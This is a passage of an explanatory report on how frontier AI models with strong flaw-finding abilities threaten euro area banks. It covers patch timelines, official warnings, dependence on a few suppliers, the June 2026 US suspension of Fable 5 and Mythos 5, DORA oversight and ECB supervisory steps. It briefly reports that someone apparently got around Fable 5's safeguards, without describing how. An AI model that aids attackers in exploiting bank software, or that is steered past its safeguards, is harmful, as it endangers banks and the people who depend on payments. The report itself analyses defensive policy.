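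Mythos gained this ability through general improvements in writing code, reasoning and working independently, not through specific training by Anthropic, so other developers could expect to reach it too. OpenAI soon announced similar models. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Wendelborn et al., 2026), a special feature of the ECB's November *Financial Stability Review*, found that Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler cybersecurity tests within four months. *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that only the most advanced models could pass the harder tests. Many Chinese models are cheap, and anyone can download and modify them, so their developers cannot withdraw them if criminals start using them.

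Adrian and colleagues argue that the main danger is greater scale, not new kinds of attack. Banks use much of the same software, so a flaw in a common program exposes many banks. Finding such a flaw used to take a skilled specialist weeks or months, and using it against a particular bank took more work. If a model can do much of this work, groups that lacked the means for a sophisticated attack can attempt one, and a capable group can attempt many at once.

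Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone fixes them. By convention, a researcher who discovers a serious flaw tells the software's maker privately and often waits up to 90 days before publishing it. The maker uses that time to write a correction, called a patch, which every user then has to install. A patch gives attackers a clue to where the flaw was, and AI models can use that clue to find the flaw very quickly. This is one reason the ESRB warned that weeks could shrink to hours.

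Suppose a bank takes 10 days to test and install a patch for a software flaw. If attackers need 21 days to build an attack, the bank finishes 11 days before they can use it. If they need only one day, they can attack the bank for the remaining nine days. With 20 such flaws a year, and no overlap between the nine-day periods, the bank would be vulnerable for 180 days a year instead of none. It could install patches without testing them, but a faulty patch might itself stop the bank's payments.

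In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide, including some at banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, but staff at many companies had to repair machines by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion. The outage did not become a financial crisis, partly because the cause was soon known and the main payment systems kept working. A bank that has to install many urgent patches every week runs this kind of risk much more often.

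Flaws may also be discovered faster than they can be repaired. Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers found them. But many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who cannot work faster just because they receive more reports from a model. In early December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. Banks assess each flaw separately and repair the most serious ones first. The ESRB warns that if too many are serious, the lesser flaws stay open for longer, and attackers can combine several of them into a more powerful attack.

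### Whether attackers are gaining the advantage

The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how people use the newest models outside tests, so it is hard to tell how much the models have helped attackers so far. Adrian and colleagues report that the time between a flaw being published and the first known attack using it has fallen markedly in recent years. Attackers also now exploit more flaws on or before the day of publication. Both trends began before Mythos, so the new models cannot be their only cause.

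Faster discovery of flaws could lead to more attacks even if attackers exploit only a small, steady share of those known. If they exploit one in a hundred, for example, an increase in known flaws from 50,000 to 100,000 would raise the number exploited from 500 to 1,000. But once a flaw is found, attackers still have to get into a particular bank, avoid detection, and profit from the attack or achieve some political aim.

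Two other sources of data on attacks cannot establish how much more often attackers now disable banks. Adrian and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike estimate that activity by attackers who use AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025, but some of that increase must come from existing attackers adopting AI. The database behind the ECB's special feature covers publicly reported attacks that have a political side or affect critical infrastructure, so it leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals who only want money. Its inclusion rules became broader in February 2023, which may explain part of the later rise in recorded attacks.

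Defenders have the same tools and some advantages in using them. A software company can search its own code before selling it, and once customers install a patch for a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw against them. The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier technologies have, but it sees a "decisive" advantage for attackers in the short to medium term.

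Defenders have more to lose from a mistake than attackers do. An attacker can try many methods and needs only one to work. A bank must keep its services running, test each change and often wait for a supplier's patch, and some of its systems may be too old to repair properly. Access to the best models is also uneven, and in June European institutions temporarily lost all access to one of them, Mythos. These problems may ease as companies fix old flaws, but new software also contains flaws, and the models that search for them keep improving.

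Much will therefore depend on banks' defences, and many are weak. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest yearly review found cyber or other computing deficiencies at 92% of lenders. A deficiency can be minor, but nearly three-quarters of the banks received poor scores.

### The warnings from Georgieva and Lagarde

In April, Georgieva warned that the global monetary system was not ready for cyber threats from AI, according to The News' *IMF chief warns global monetary system not ready for AI cyber threats* (2026). In June, she said the capabilities of models like Mythos could destroy the financial system "in the wrong hands". She was speaking to journalists while presenting the IMF's yearly review of the euro area, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*.

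Lagarde told governments that patching is expensive and that they should budget for it. She wanted rich countries to help poorer ones defend themselves, because attackers would use any big weakness in a closely connected system. She noted that there is no global cybersecurity organization and found it hard to imagine one in the current political climate.

The word "destroy" is stronger than the research supports. Eisenbach and colleagues describe a severe shortage of cash that a central bank could do a lot to relieve, and the IMF's own experts write about material and fast-growing risks. According to Dawn's *IMF warns of ‘inevitable’ AI cyber threats* (2026), the IMF argued in May that attackers will inevitably get through some defences, so banks should also limit how far an incident can spread and recover quickly. That advice makes sense only if the system can survive a successful attack.

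At her regular press conference on interest rates on 11 June, six days before the Venice speech, a journalist asked Lagarde whether models such as Mythos posed a potential systemic risk to European banks. She did not answer yes or no. According to the ECB's transcript, she said that the central banks had to protect themselves and that supervisors had to make sure the banks did too. Not all of them had the latest tools, but they could still install patches and take other precautions. She thought the risks so far might be "the tip of the iceberg" and that governments should discuss joint governance. Her call for global governance in Venice therefore arose at least partly from cybersecurity, where a model developed in one country can help someone in a second country attack a bank in a third.

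Official warnings then became more explicit. In July, the ESRB called the new models a source of systemic risk and formally warned that operators and authorities must protect important payment and settlement systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB's accompanying analysis includes a hypothetical scenario in which a hostile state attacks several of these systems at once and spreads false information to frighten the public. The ESRB does not estimate how likely this is. On 16 November, Vujčić told a conference in Frankfurt that rapid progress in AI's cyber capabilities carried risks with systemic effects, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

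His foreword to the November Review was more balanced. He wrote that growing cyber threats and heavy reliance on a few outside providers were increasing operational risk, but that the ECB judged euro area banks to be in a strong position to absorb shocks. Their spare cash would help them through a few days of missing payments, but it would help little if records were corrupted.

Lagarde gave her strongest warning on 20 November, at a banking congress in Frankfurt. She said that cyber threats amplified by AI agents might be the biggest immediate challenge for finance, and that the combination kept her awake at night. She said the attackers are often anonymous and hard to trace, and that some are funded by "toxic" states that want to destabilize the world. She thought policymakers had paid too little attention. Her remarks come from a Reuters report that Folha de S.Paulo published in Portuguese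 as *Lagarde, do BCE, diz que ameaças cibernéticas ampliadas pela IA são sua* (2026), so her exact English words may differ.

In Venice, Lagarde had gone into most detail about the stock market. The two positions are compatible, because the most immediate threat need not be the most probable or the most expensive. A collapse in AI investment would probably take months to spread through funds and lenders, giving central banks time to respond. In the American simulations, however, a payment failure at a single bank left others short of cash by the same evening.

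## How dependence on a few AI companies creates risk

A bank can lose a vital service even if nobody attacks it, because its supplier may break down, deliver a faulty product or stop serving it. If hundreds of banks use the same supplier, they all have the problem at once. In Venice, Lagarde gave the example of an order from Washington that had cut Europe off from two of the most capable AI models the previous weekend. Banks do not yet rely on such models for their most essential work, so the immediate danger was small. It would be much greater if AI ran the payment system, as Lagarde expects it to within a few years.

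### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. This was the first known use of export controls on a language model, as Nachez (2026) noted in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*. Earlier controls had covered hardware such as chips.

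The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could find. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive had refused.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day, in a message quoted by Willison (2026). Fable 5 returned gradually. Mythos 5 went to American organizations first, and foreign partners were to follow after talks with the government, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later, euro area banks still had no access to Mythos, TechCentral.ie reported in *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy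 by 31 October* (2026).

The suspension lasted about 18 days and the models were still off when Lagarde spoke, so she can't have meant that it lasted 90 minutes, as the translation in Il Sole 24 Ore has it. According to a source quoted by Fortune, which Nachez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to the government. Lagarde may well have said that access ended within 90 minutes, which a translation program could easily get wrong. Most banks could cope with losing a service for 90 minutes, but losing one for 18 days at 90 minutes' notice is much harder.

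### Why there are so few suppliers

American developers produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese developers produced 35, and France and the United Kingdom produced one each. Lagarde gave these figures in Vienna on 14 September, according to the Next Web report *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026). She added that the United States hosts three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity and Europe hosts 5%.

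Cloud computing is also concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding about 70% of the European market across all types of customer. Comparable figures for the AI models that euro area banks use are hard to find, partly because a bank may not know which model is in the software it buys. ECB research from November warned that banks rely on a concentrated group of model and cloud providers and called for better data, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

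The main reason for the concentration is cost. In *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, a lecture given in Bologna in March, Lagarde (2026) said the largest training runs cost nearly a billion dollars, while serving one more customer costs almost nothing. To recover $1 billion, a developer with 1,000 equal customers could charge each of them $1 million, while one with only ten would have to charge each $100 million. Big developers can therefore undercut small ones. A Bank of England group on AI similarly concluded that concentration "arises from underlying characteristics of AI provision", as quoted in Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience*.

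Banks are less dependent than these figures suggest, because they mostly develop their own AI tools, according to Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems*, a summary of Lane's March speech. They use outside specialists mainly for cybersecurity and for reports to regulators. But a tool a bank builds itself may still run on a rented cloud or contain another company's model.

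### Outages, flaws and withdrawal

Three problems can arise at a shared supplier, and a backup that helps with one may be useless for another. The switching times in the table are rough estimates because they depend on how deeply a bank has built the service into its systems.

| Problem | What fails | What a bank can fall back on | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The service stops working | A second supplier, older software or staff | Minutes to hours with a tested backup, otherwise weeks or months |
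| Shared flaw | The service works but gives wrong answers | An earlier version, a different model or human checks | Often hours once someone finds the flaw, but finding it can take months |
| Withdrawal of access | The supplier stops serving the bank | A model that the order or decision doesn't cover, or staff | As for an outage, but the service may never return |

Outages are the most familiar risk. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for about 15 hours, including those of several British banks. Outside providers cause about a third of technology failures at EU financial firms (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*).

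Moving to a big cloud company can make each bank more reliable but the banking system more fragile. Suppose 100 banks each run their own computers, which fail on 1% of days. On an average day, one bank's systems are down, and the other banks can manage. If the failures are independent, ten or more banks' systems will be down together about once in 36,000 years. Suppose all 100 banks then move to a cloud service that fails on only 0.1% of days. Each bank's systems now fail a tenth as often, but all 100 banks' systems fail together about once every three years. Real cloud companies reduce this risk by spreading their customers over many separate data centres, though the Virginia fault shows that this separation is imperfect.

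Most outages end before an unprepared bank could move to another provider. EU law gives cloud customers a right to switch, but allows up to two months' notice and then normally 30 days for the move, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically impossible. In an emergency, only a backup the bank has already tested is of much use.

A shared flaw is harder to notice because nothing stops working. Suppose 50 banks each lend €100 million a week using credit tools based on the same AI model. After an update, the model underestimates the risk of some borrowers, and an extra 2% of new loans will go bad. If the banks take a year to notice, they will have lent €260 billion, of which an extra €5.2 billion will go bad. They could then switch to another model for new loans, but they would still have the bad loans they had already made.

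Fifty banks could probably absorb that loss, but if each had used an unrelated model, their errors would have partly cancelled out. A bank might also have wondered why its competitors were rejecting borrowers it accepted. The ECB research found that institutions using the same technology can share risks even when they use it for different tasks. For example, a weakness in a shared model might lead one bank to miss fraud and another to misjudge a company's accounts.

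Withdrawal of access differs from an outage because the supplier's engineers cannot fix it. In June, a bank using Fable 5 could have gone back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover, and few banks can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days. A broader order against all advanced American models would be far more disruptive, because a bank's second and third suppliers are likely to be American too. The bank might also get no compensation, because most contracts with AI providers let them suspend the service to comply with regulation, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *Who pulls the plug* (2026).

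In Vienna, Lagarde described the power to cut off access as "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe". She said another government could threaten to use it in talks on tariffs or digital taxes, and that a withdrawal would reach every sector at once. The US government gave national security as its reason for the June order, and Americans lost access too, so the order is not an example of such bargaining. A threat can influence negotiations even if nobody carries it out, though a long cut-off would also be expensive for the United States, whose leading technology companies earn about a quarter of their revenue in Europe, according to a figure Lagarde gave in March.

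Any of the three problems could lead to a financial crisis if AI were essential to payments. Banks that could not send money would leave others short of cash, as in the New York Fed economists' simulation of a shared provider's failure. As long as AI mainly assists staff, losing it would more likely cause delays and extra costs. Losing a cloud company could already be much worse, because banks run some of their core systems in the cloud.

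An AI developer that many banks rely on could also become too big to fail, meaning that governments might feel obliged to rescue it if it went bankrupt. In *The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, 2024), ECB economists included this among the dangers of relying on a few AI suppliers.

### What EU authorities can do about suppliers

Until recently, European financial supervisors dealt with technology companies mostly through the banks that hired them. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors directly oversee the most important third-party providers. It also requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and to plan how they would leave any provider that supports a critical function.

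The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets use these registers to decide which providers are critical, as ESMA explained in *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The law gives them four criteria:

- how much a large failure at the provider would disrupt financial services
- how important the financial firms that use it are
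- how far those firms rely on it for critical functions
- how hard it would be to replace

On 18 November 2025, EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical ICT third-party providers. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models.

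One of the three authorities leads the oversight of each company. Its team analyses the company's risks every year, demands reports and carries out inspections. About 30 supervisors were due to start this work in 2026, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*. That is fewer than two per company, and some of the companies are among the largest in the world. Banks remain responsible for managing their own risks.

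The supervisors can impose daily penalties on a provider that withholds information or refuses an inspection, but their advice on running the service more safely is not binding. If a provider ignores that advice, the last resort is to order banks to stop using it, which would cause the same disruption as the provider withdrawing access.

DORA is most useful against outages. Inspectors can check whether a cloud company's backups are separate and whether it has tested them. They are less likely to find a subtle flaw in an AI model that even its developer may miss. The exit plans help with all three problems if the bank has practised them and the alternative doesn't depend on the same supplier.

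The EU's Dora law cannot override a foreign government's order. Its list of third-party providers names some American companies' European subsidiaries, but Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that EU regulators may still have limited control over the cloud providers. An Irish subsidiary cannot keep running an American model if US law forbids the parent company from providing it. If Anthropic had been on the list in June, supervisors might have known sooner which banks would be affected, but Anthropic would still have had to switch off the models.

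Officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December indicated that DORA oversight could eventually extend to specialist AI companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that the European Commission was also planning in October to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the market power of big technology platforms.

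### Lagarde's case for European AI

Lagarde wants Europe to develop its own AI and finance it through a capital markets union, partly because some promising European companies run out of money as they grow. In *Panel remarks about the European economy*, delivered in Geneva in August, Lagarde (2026) said that fast-growing young companies in the EU and San Francisco raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year the EU companies have raised about 50% less. About 12% of the EU companies have moved abroad, mostly to the United States.

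Banks are a poor source of money for such companies, which may make losses for years and have little to offer as security. Shareholders can accept that risk in return for a share of the profits, but Europe's capital markets are mostly national and too small for the biggest projects.

Lagarde also blamed divisions in the market for goods and services. She cited a study of how firms respond to competitors' AI investment. For each 1-percentage-point rise in the share of domestic competitors that a firm believes are investing in AI, its own planned AI investment rate rises by about 0.6 points. Competitors in other countries have little effect. If more firms competed across borders, the pressure to invest would spread between countries too, and a successful company would have more customers.

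In September, Lagarde said that Europe already has too few data centres to meet its own demand, and that on current trends the shortfall will grow more than sixfold within a decade. She put the cost of closing the gap at up to €600 billion. According to Ecker (2026), in *Lagarde in Wien*, she argued that Europeans are financing the AI boom with their savings whether or not they benefit from it. An integrated capital market could direct more of that money into European projects.

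She also wanted Europe to make itself indispensable to others. Her example was the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If the United States needs ASML's machines as much as Europe needs American models, neither side can easily cut off the other. Sigl-Glöckner (2026) argues in *Europe's trump cards* that Europe already has such leverage, because it can close its large market or withhold products that others need. But using it would hurt Europe too, and it works slowly. A threat to stop selling chip machines might deter a cut-off, but it would not immediately restore a bank's fraud filter after one.

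EU leaders have asked for agreement by the end of 2026 on the laws that would integrate capital markets. The Commission has also proposed "EU Inc.", an optional legal form that would let a company operate under one set of rules throughout the EU. Euronews reported that member states were still divided in August, particularly over whether to centralize supervision of these markets.

### Objections and alternatives

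The data centres would be expensive, but Europe could afford them. Spread over ten years, €600 billion is €60 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the EU's GDP. But Europe would still depend on chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan. In March, Lagarde cited an estimate that self-sufficient chip supply chains in each major region would cost more than $1 trillion to set up and raise prices by 35% to 65%.

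Scale is a bigger obstacle. Lagarde said in the same lecture that a national AI champion "cannot survive on domestic demand alone". The EU makes up about a fifth of the global AI market, so a European developer that won half of the EU market would have about 10% of the global one. An American rival with 40% could spread the same training costs over four times as many sales. The European company would have to sell abroad, accept losses or train a cheaper and probably weaker model.

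In her March lecture, Lagarde warned against turning inward, and she later called for European AI. These positions are consistent if the aim is to hold some essential parts of the supply chain and trade for the rest. Europe would still partly depend on other countries, and perhaps on American models.

A capital markets union might also do less for European AI than she hopes. It would make investing in European companies easier, but many savers would still buy American shares if they expected higher returns. Even if the money came, data centres would take years to build.

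If firms waited for European models, or governments made them use weaker ones, Europe would also lose some of the benefits of AI. Lagarde estimates that rapid adoption could add 0.3 to 0.4% a year to productivity. At that rate, a two-year delay would leave euro-area output about 0.7% lower than it could have been, or more than €100 billion a year, until Europe caught up. That is more than the yearly cost of the data centres. Weaker models could also leave banks less protected against cyberattacks. Lagarde has recognized the danger of delay. In a speech that the ECB published in November 2025, she said Europe had missed its chance to be a first mover in AI, but could adopt it widely before the infrastructure was complete.

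Banks could reduce their dependence sooner by using several suppliers. If two services each fail on 0.1% of days and their failures are independent, both will be down on one day in a million. A bank has to pay for two contracts and test every important task on both models, but it can then switch within hours. The failures would not be independent if both models run on the same cloud, which a bank may not notice, or if one government can order both suppliers to stop.

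Open-weight models offer better protection against such an order. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers produced by training, so a bank can download a model and run it on its own computers, where nobody can switch it off remotely. Mistral, the leading French developer, publishes the weights of many of its models. However, most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and a bank may worry about hidden weaknesses or lose access to later versions. Running a model also requires chips and skilled staff, which may be too expensive for small banks.

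A bank could use the best American model for most work and keep a downloaded open-weight model as a backup for the few tasks that cannot wait, such as screening payments for fraud. The backup would be less capable, but that may be acceptable for a few weeks. If every bank chose the same backup, though, they would all be exposed to the same flaws when they switched.

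## What the ECB has done to prepare banks

The ECB has concentrated on cyberattacks. In 2024 it tested how 109 banks would recover from one, and in July 2026 it asked every bank it supervises directly for a plan to deal with AI-assisted attacks. It can force a bank to repair its backups, but it has no authority over the companies that develop AI, the hedge funds that use AI to trade, or the American stock market.

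### The test of 109 banks

The test that Lagarde mentioned in Venice took place in the first half of 2024. The results, which the ECB (2024) published on 26 July, describe a fictional scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had severely damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The ECB directly supervised 113 banks at the time and left a few out of the test for reasons such as restructuring.

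Every bank filled in a questionnaire and sent documents to support its answers. It had to show that it could:

- start its crisis plan and find other ways to operate while its systems were down
- work out which services the attack would affect, and how
- keep customers, suppliers and law enforcement informed
- restore data from backups and get the damaged systems running again
- improve its plans afterwards

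The ECB chose 28 of the banks, with different business models and locations, for a tougher exercise. These banks had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them. The other 81 only had to explain and document what they would do.

The ECB concluded that banks had plans for responding to and recovering from a cyberattack but needed to improve them. Supervisors told banks to work on their backups, their checks of outside suppliers and their ability to keep services going after an attack, according to The Star's *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024). The ECB also wanted banks to meet their own targets for recovery time and to estimate their possible losses properly. Each bank received individual feedback, which fed into its yearly review but did not affect the extra capital that supervisors recommend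 after a stress test.

Banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings by June 2026, according to *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), a speech that Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, gave in Zurich two weeks before Lagarde's in Venice. This is consistent with Lagarde's statement that banks had fixed most of the weaknesses, but more than a quarter of the findings were still open almost two years after the test.

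The Hong Kong Economic Journal correctly described the scenario only as a major cyberattack. The Next Web was almost certainly wrong to call it "AI-powered". The ECB did not mention AI when it described the scenario, and Elderson dated the test of 109 banks to 2024. The stress test the ECB planned for 2026 was on geopolitical risk, according to Cyprus Mail's *European banks face stress tests as geopolitical tensions hit record levels* (2026).

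### What a 2024 test can show about 2026 attackers

The test is still relevant despite its age because its scenario assumed that prevention had failed, so it did not matter how the attackers got in. A bank that can rebuild its databases after a human hacker corrupts them can probably also rebuild them after an AI agent does.

The test cannot show how often a bank will have to do this. Elderson expects AI to reduce the cost of finding and exploiting flaws, possibly by a factor of 100 or more. A bank that needs two days to recover from such an attack and used to suffer one every ten years would lose two days every year if attacks became ten times as frequent. It may also face a second attack before it has recovered from the first.

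The scenario also concentrated on damage to a bank's own databases. Elderson warned that attackers could target cloud providers, telephone networks, payment systems, and electricity and water supplies, and that a flaw in one of them could disrupt a whole sector. A bank that recovered in a day in 2024 may have relied on a cloud company's engineers, who could not help fifty banks at once.

The number of cyber incidents that banks reported rose sharply up to the end of 2024. The figures for 2025 are not comparable because DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, changed the reporting thresholds, so the ECB's own records do not show how attacks have changed since the test. Since 2023 the ECB has also rehearsed its own response to a large attack, including one that disables the supervisors' computers.

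### The letter to chief executives

The ECB sent the promised letter on 7 July 2026. Claudia Buch, who chairs the Supervisory Board, signed it, although The Next Web had reported that Lagarde would write it herself. It went to the chief executives of all the banks the ECB supervises directly, including the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, as Pape reported in *ECB tells banks* (2026). Before the Venice speech, the ECB had already decided to send the letter. Elderson announced it in Zurich, a week after the ECB met banks to discuss frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time.

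In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and deadlines. In the short term, she wanted banks to:

- identify and protect the systems that attackers can reach from the internet
- install patches faster and in larger numbers
- get better at detecting intruders, with the help of AI where appropriate
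- check whether their technology suppliers are ready for faster patching
- make sure they have enough money and staff for all of this

In the longer term, banks should replace outdated systems and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. Buch advised them to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. She also suggested exercises that simulate large numbers of very fast attacks, previously unknown flaws that affect many systems, and the loss of a cloud service. These exercises would fill most of the gaps in the 2024 test.

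In *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman called the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. The law did not change, because Buch relied on DORA. She set no minimum budget and no maximum number of days for installing a patch. This allows for differences between banks, but it also lets a bank submit a plan that looks thorough and changes little. The letter's effect therefore depends largely on how strictly supervisors judge the plans.

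Elderson acknowledged that small and medium-sized banks may struggle to afford the necessary IT spending. In May, euro area banks still had no access to Mythos, while large American banks were already using it to find their own weaknesses. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Elderson said that month, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Banks can do most of what Buch asked for without the best model, such as listing their exposed systems and installing patches, though they will find fewer unknown flaws in their own software.

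To free up staff, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to adjust some inspections. As a result, it will know less about the banks' computer systems for several months. By 9 November it was assessing the action plans, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for the euro area's finance ministers. It intends to compare the plans and share good ideas with all the banks.

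### Other steps in 2026

The European Systemic Risk Board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). National authorities then extended the effort beyond the banks the ECB supervises directly. On 17 July the Bank of Italy and the Italian insurance supervisor asked banks, other financial firms and insurers to assess how advanced AI affects their cybersecurity, with reports due by 31 December, according to Diritto Bancario's *Cybersecurity e Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). The EU's banking, insurance and securities markets authorities are also working with national supervisors on common expectations, Regulation Tomorrow reported.

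The European Banking Authority (EBA) helps write the common rules for EU banks but leaves most supervision to others. According to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026), the EBA's November risk assessment recommends that banks improve their ability to respond and recover, detect and contain attacks sooner, share more information with one another, and carry out threat-led penetration tests.

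In a threat-led penetration test, specialists imitate a real attacker and try to break into a bank's live systems. This complements the ECB's 2024 test by checking whether the bank can keep attackers out and how quickly it notices them. DORA already requires the firms that authorities select to run such tests at least every three years. AI models improve within months, so a bank that passes one test may be vulnerable well before the next.

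The ECB finished its yearly review of banks in November. Walker reported computing deficiencies at 92% of lenders, or about 99 banks if the figure applies to all 108 mentioned in *Sicurezza informatica banche* (2026). This is consistent with Elderson's statement that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the test findings, because the 92% is a share of banks, not of findings. If each of 100 banks had eight findings and fixed six, three-quarters of the findings would be fixed, but every bank would still have a weakness. The yearly review also covers more than recovery from a cyberattack.

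The deficiencies did not lead to a general increase in capital requirements, which the ECB (2026) kept broadly stable for 2027.

### How supervisors turn a finding into action

Suppose a bank plans to restore payments within one day of an attack, but its backups take five days to restore. The delay would also affect other banks. In the New York Fed economists' simulation, the shortage of reserves after one bank stopped paying was about eight times as large on the fifth day as on the first.

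Each bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB and national staff, which can demand documents and data. The ECB would probably start by having this team ask for the results of the bank's last recovery test. If the bank replied that it had only estimated how long recovery would take, the ECB could send inspectors to time a full recovery. They might find that the bank restores its databases one after another and has never practised the whole sequence.

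After the inspection, the ECB lists its findings and agrees a deadline with the bank, perhaps six months away. A sensible bank fixes the problem then, since it needs working backups anyway. If the bank doesn't fix it, the ECB can issue a binding decision that sets a date by which the bank must be able to restore payments within one day. The ECB can also restrict some of the bank's business until then. The bank has a right to comment before the decision and can challenge it in the EU's courts.

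The 2026 review led to measures for 78 banks, according to trend's *EZB* (2026). A year earlier, the ECB (2025) reported that the measures requiring banks to make changes, rather than hold more capital, mainly targeted credit risk, governance and capital adequacy. Supervisors have to divide their attention between cybersecurity and these older concerns.

The next step is to require extra capital, which the ECB sets for each bank as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. These count risky loans more heavily than safe ones. The requirement for 2026 was 1.2% overall. If the bank has €100 billion in risk-weighted assets and the ECB raises its requirement by a quarter of a percentage point, the bank needs another €250 million of capital, most of it equity. This gives the bank a reason to hurry and helps it absorb losses from an attack, but its backups still take five days. Elderson warned in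 Zurich that even a bank with plenty of capital and cash can be unable to operate.

If the bank still disobeys the binding decision, the ECB can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the bank's average daily turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A bank with a yearly turnover of €5 billion would pay up to €685,000 a day, or about €125 million over six months. Actual penalties can be much smaller. In November 2025 the ECB charged the Spanish bank Abanca €187,650 for failing to assess its climate risks on time.

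The whole process could easily take two years. The ECB can skip steps in an emergency, but it cannot install the bank's backup system itself. The slow pace protects banks from hasty orders and gives them time to change complicated systems safely. But attackers can exploit a new flaw within hours, so the ECB asked all the banks for plans in July instead of waiting to inspect each one.

### Whether regulation can stop AI

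European regulation can stop some uses of AI and keep a particular model off the European market, but Lagarde was right that it cannot stop AI as a whole.

The EU's AI Act covers developers as well as users. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Systemic risk is broader in the Act than in finance and includes large-scale harm to public safety or society. Developers that offer such a model in the EU must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

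The Act classifies most AI that banks use to assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, which makes it subject to rules on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Lending to companies and trading in securities are not listed as high-risk uses, so the Act does little to prevent trading systems from all selling at once.

The ECB can fill some of this gap as a supervisor. If a bank cannot control the risks of an AI agent, the ECB can order the bank to limit how much money the agent can move, have a person approve large transactions, or stop using the agent. These powers apply only to banks, so the ECB cannot tell a developer how to train or test a model, even if every bank it supervises depends on that model.

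Much of the danger comes from people whom neither the Commission nor the ECB can reach. The Act mostly does not apply to a model that a foreign company never offers in the EU, but a criminal abroad could still use that model to attack a European bank. The Commission also cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model from the European market might even help attackers by depriving European banks of a defensive tool.

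In June, the American government showed that a government can shut off a frontier model within hours if it has authority over the developer. It had no such authority over Chinese developers, whose models remained available. An effective response therefore needs people outside the financial sector. In its formal warning, the ESRB (2026) listed AI providers, software companies, security firms and the maintainers of open-source programs among those who must take part, but it cannot compel any of them.

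The ECB also has little direct power over hedge funds. National securities regulators supervise the European ones, and many of the largest are in the United States or Britain. The ECB can influence them only through the banks that lend to them. The fund in the first example, with €100 million in shares and a leverage of 10, had to sell €9 million in shares after a 1% fall. If the ECB made the bank limit the fund's leverage to 5, the fund would need €20 million of its own money to hold the same shares, and the same fall would force it to sell only €4 million. But the fund could avoid this limit by borrowing from an American bank, and the American authorities might not want to impose a limit that sends business elsewhere.

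### How the measures match the risks

| Route to a crisis | Main measures in the EU | What they do not cover |
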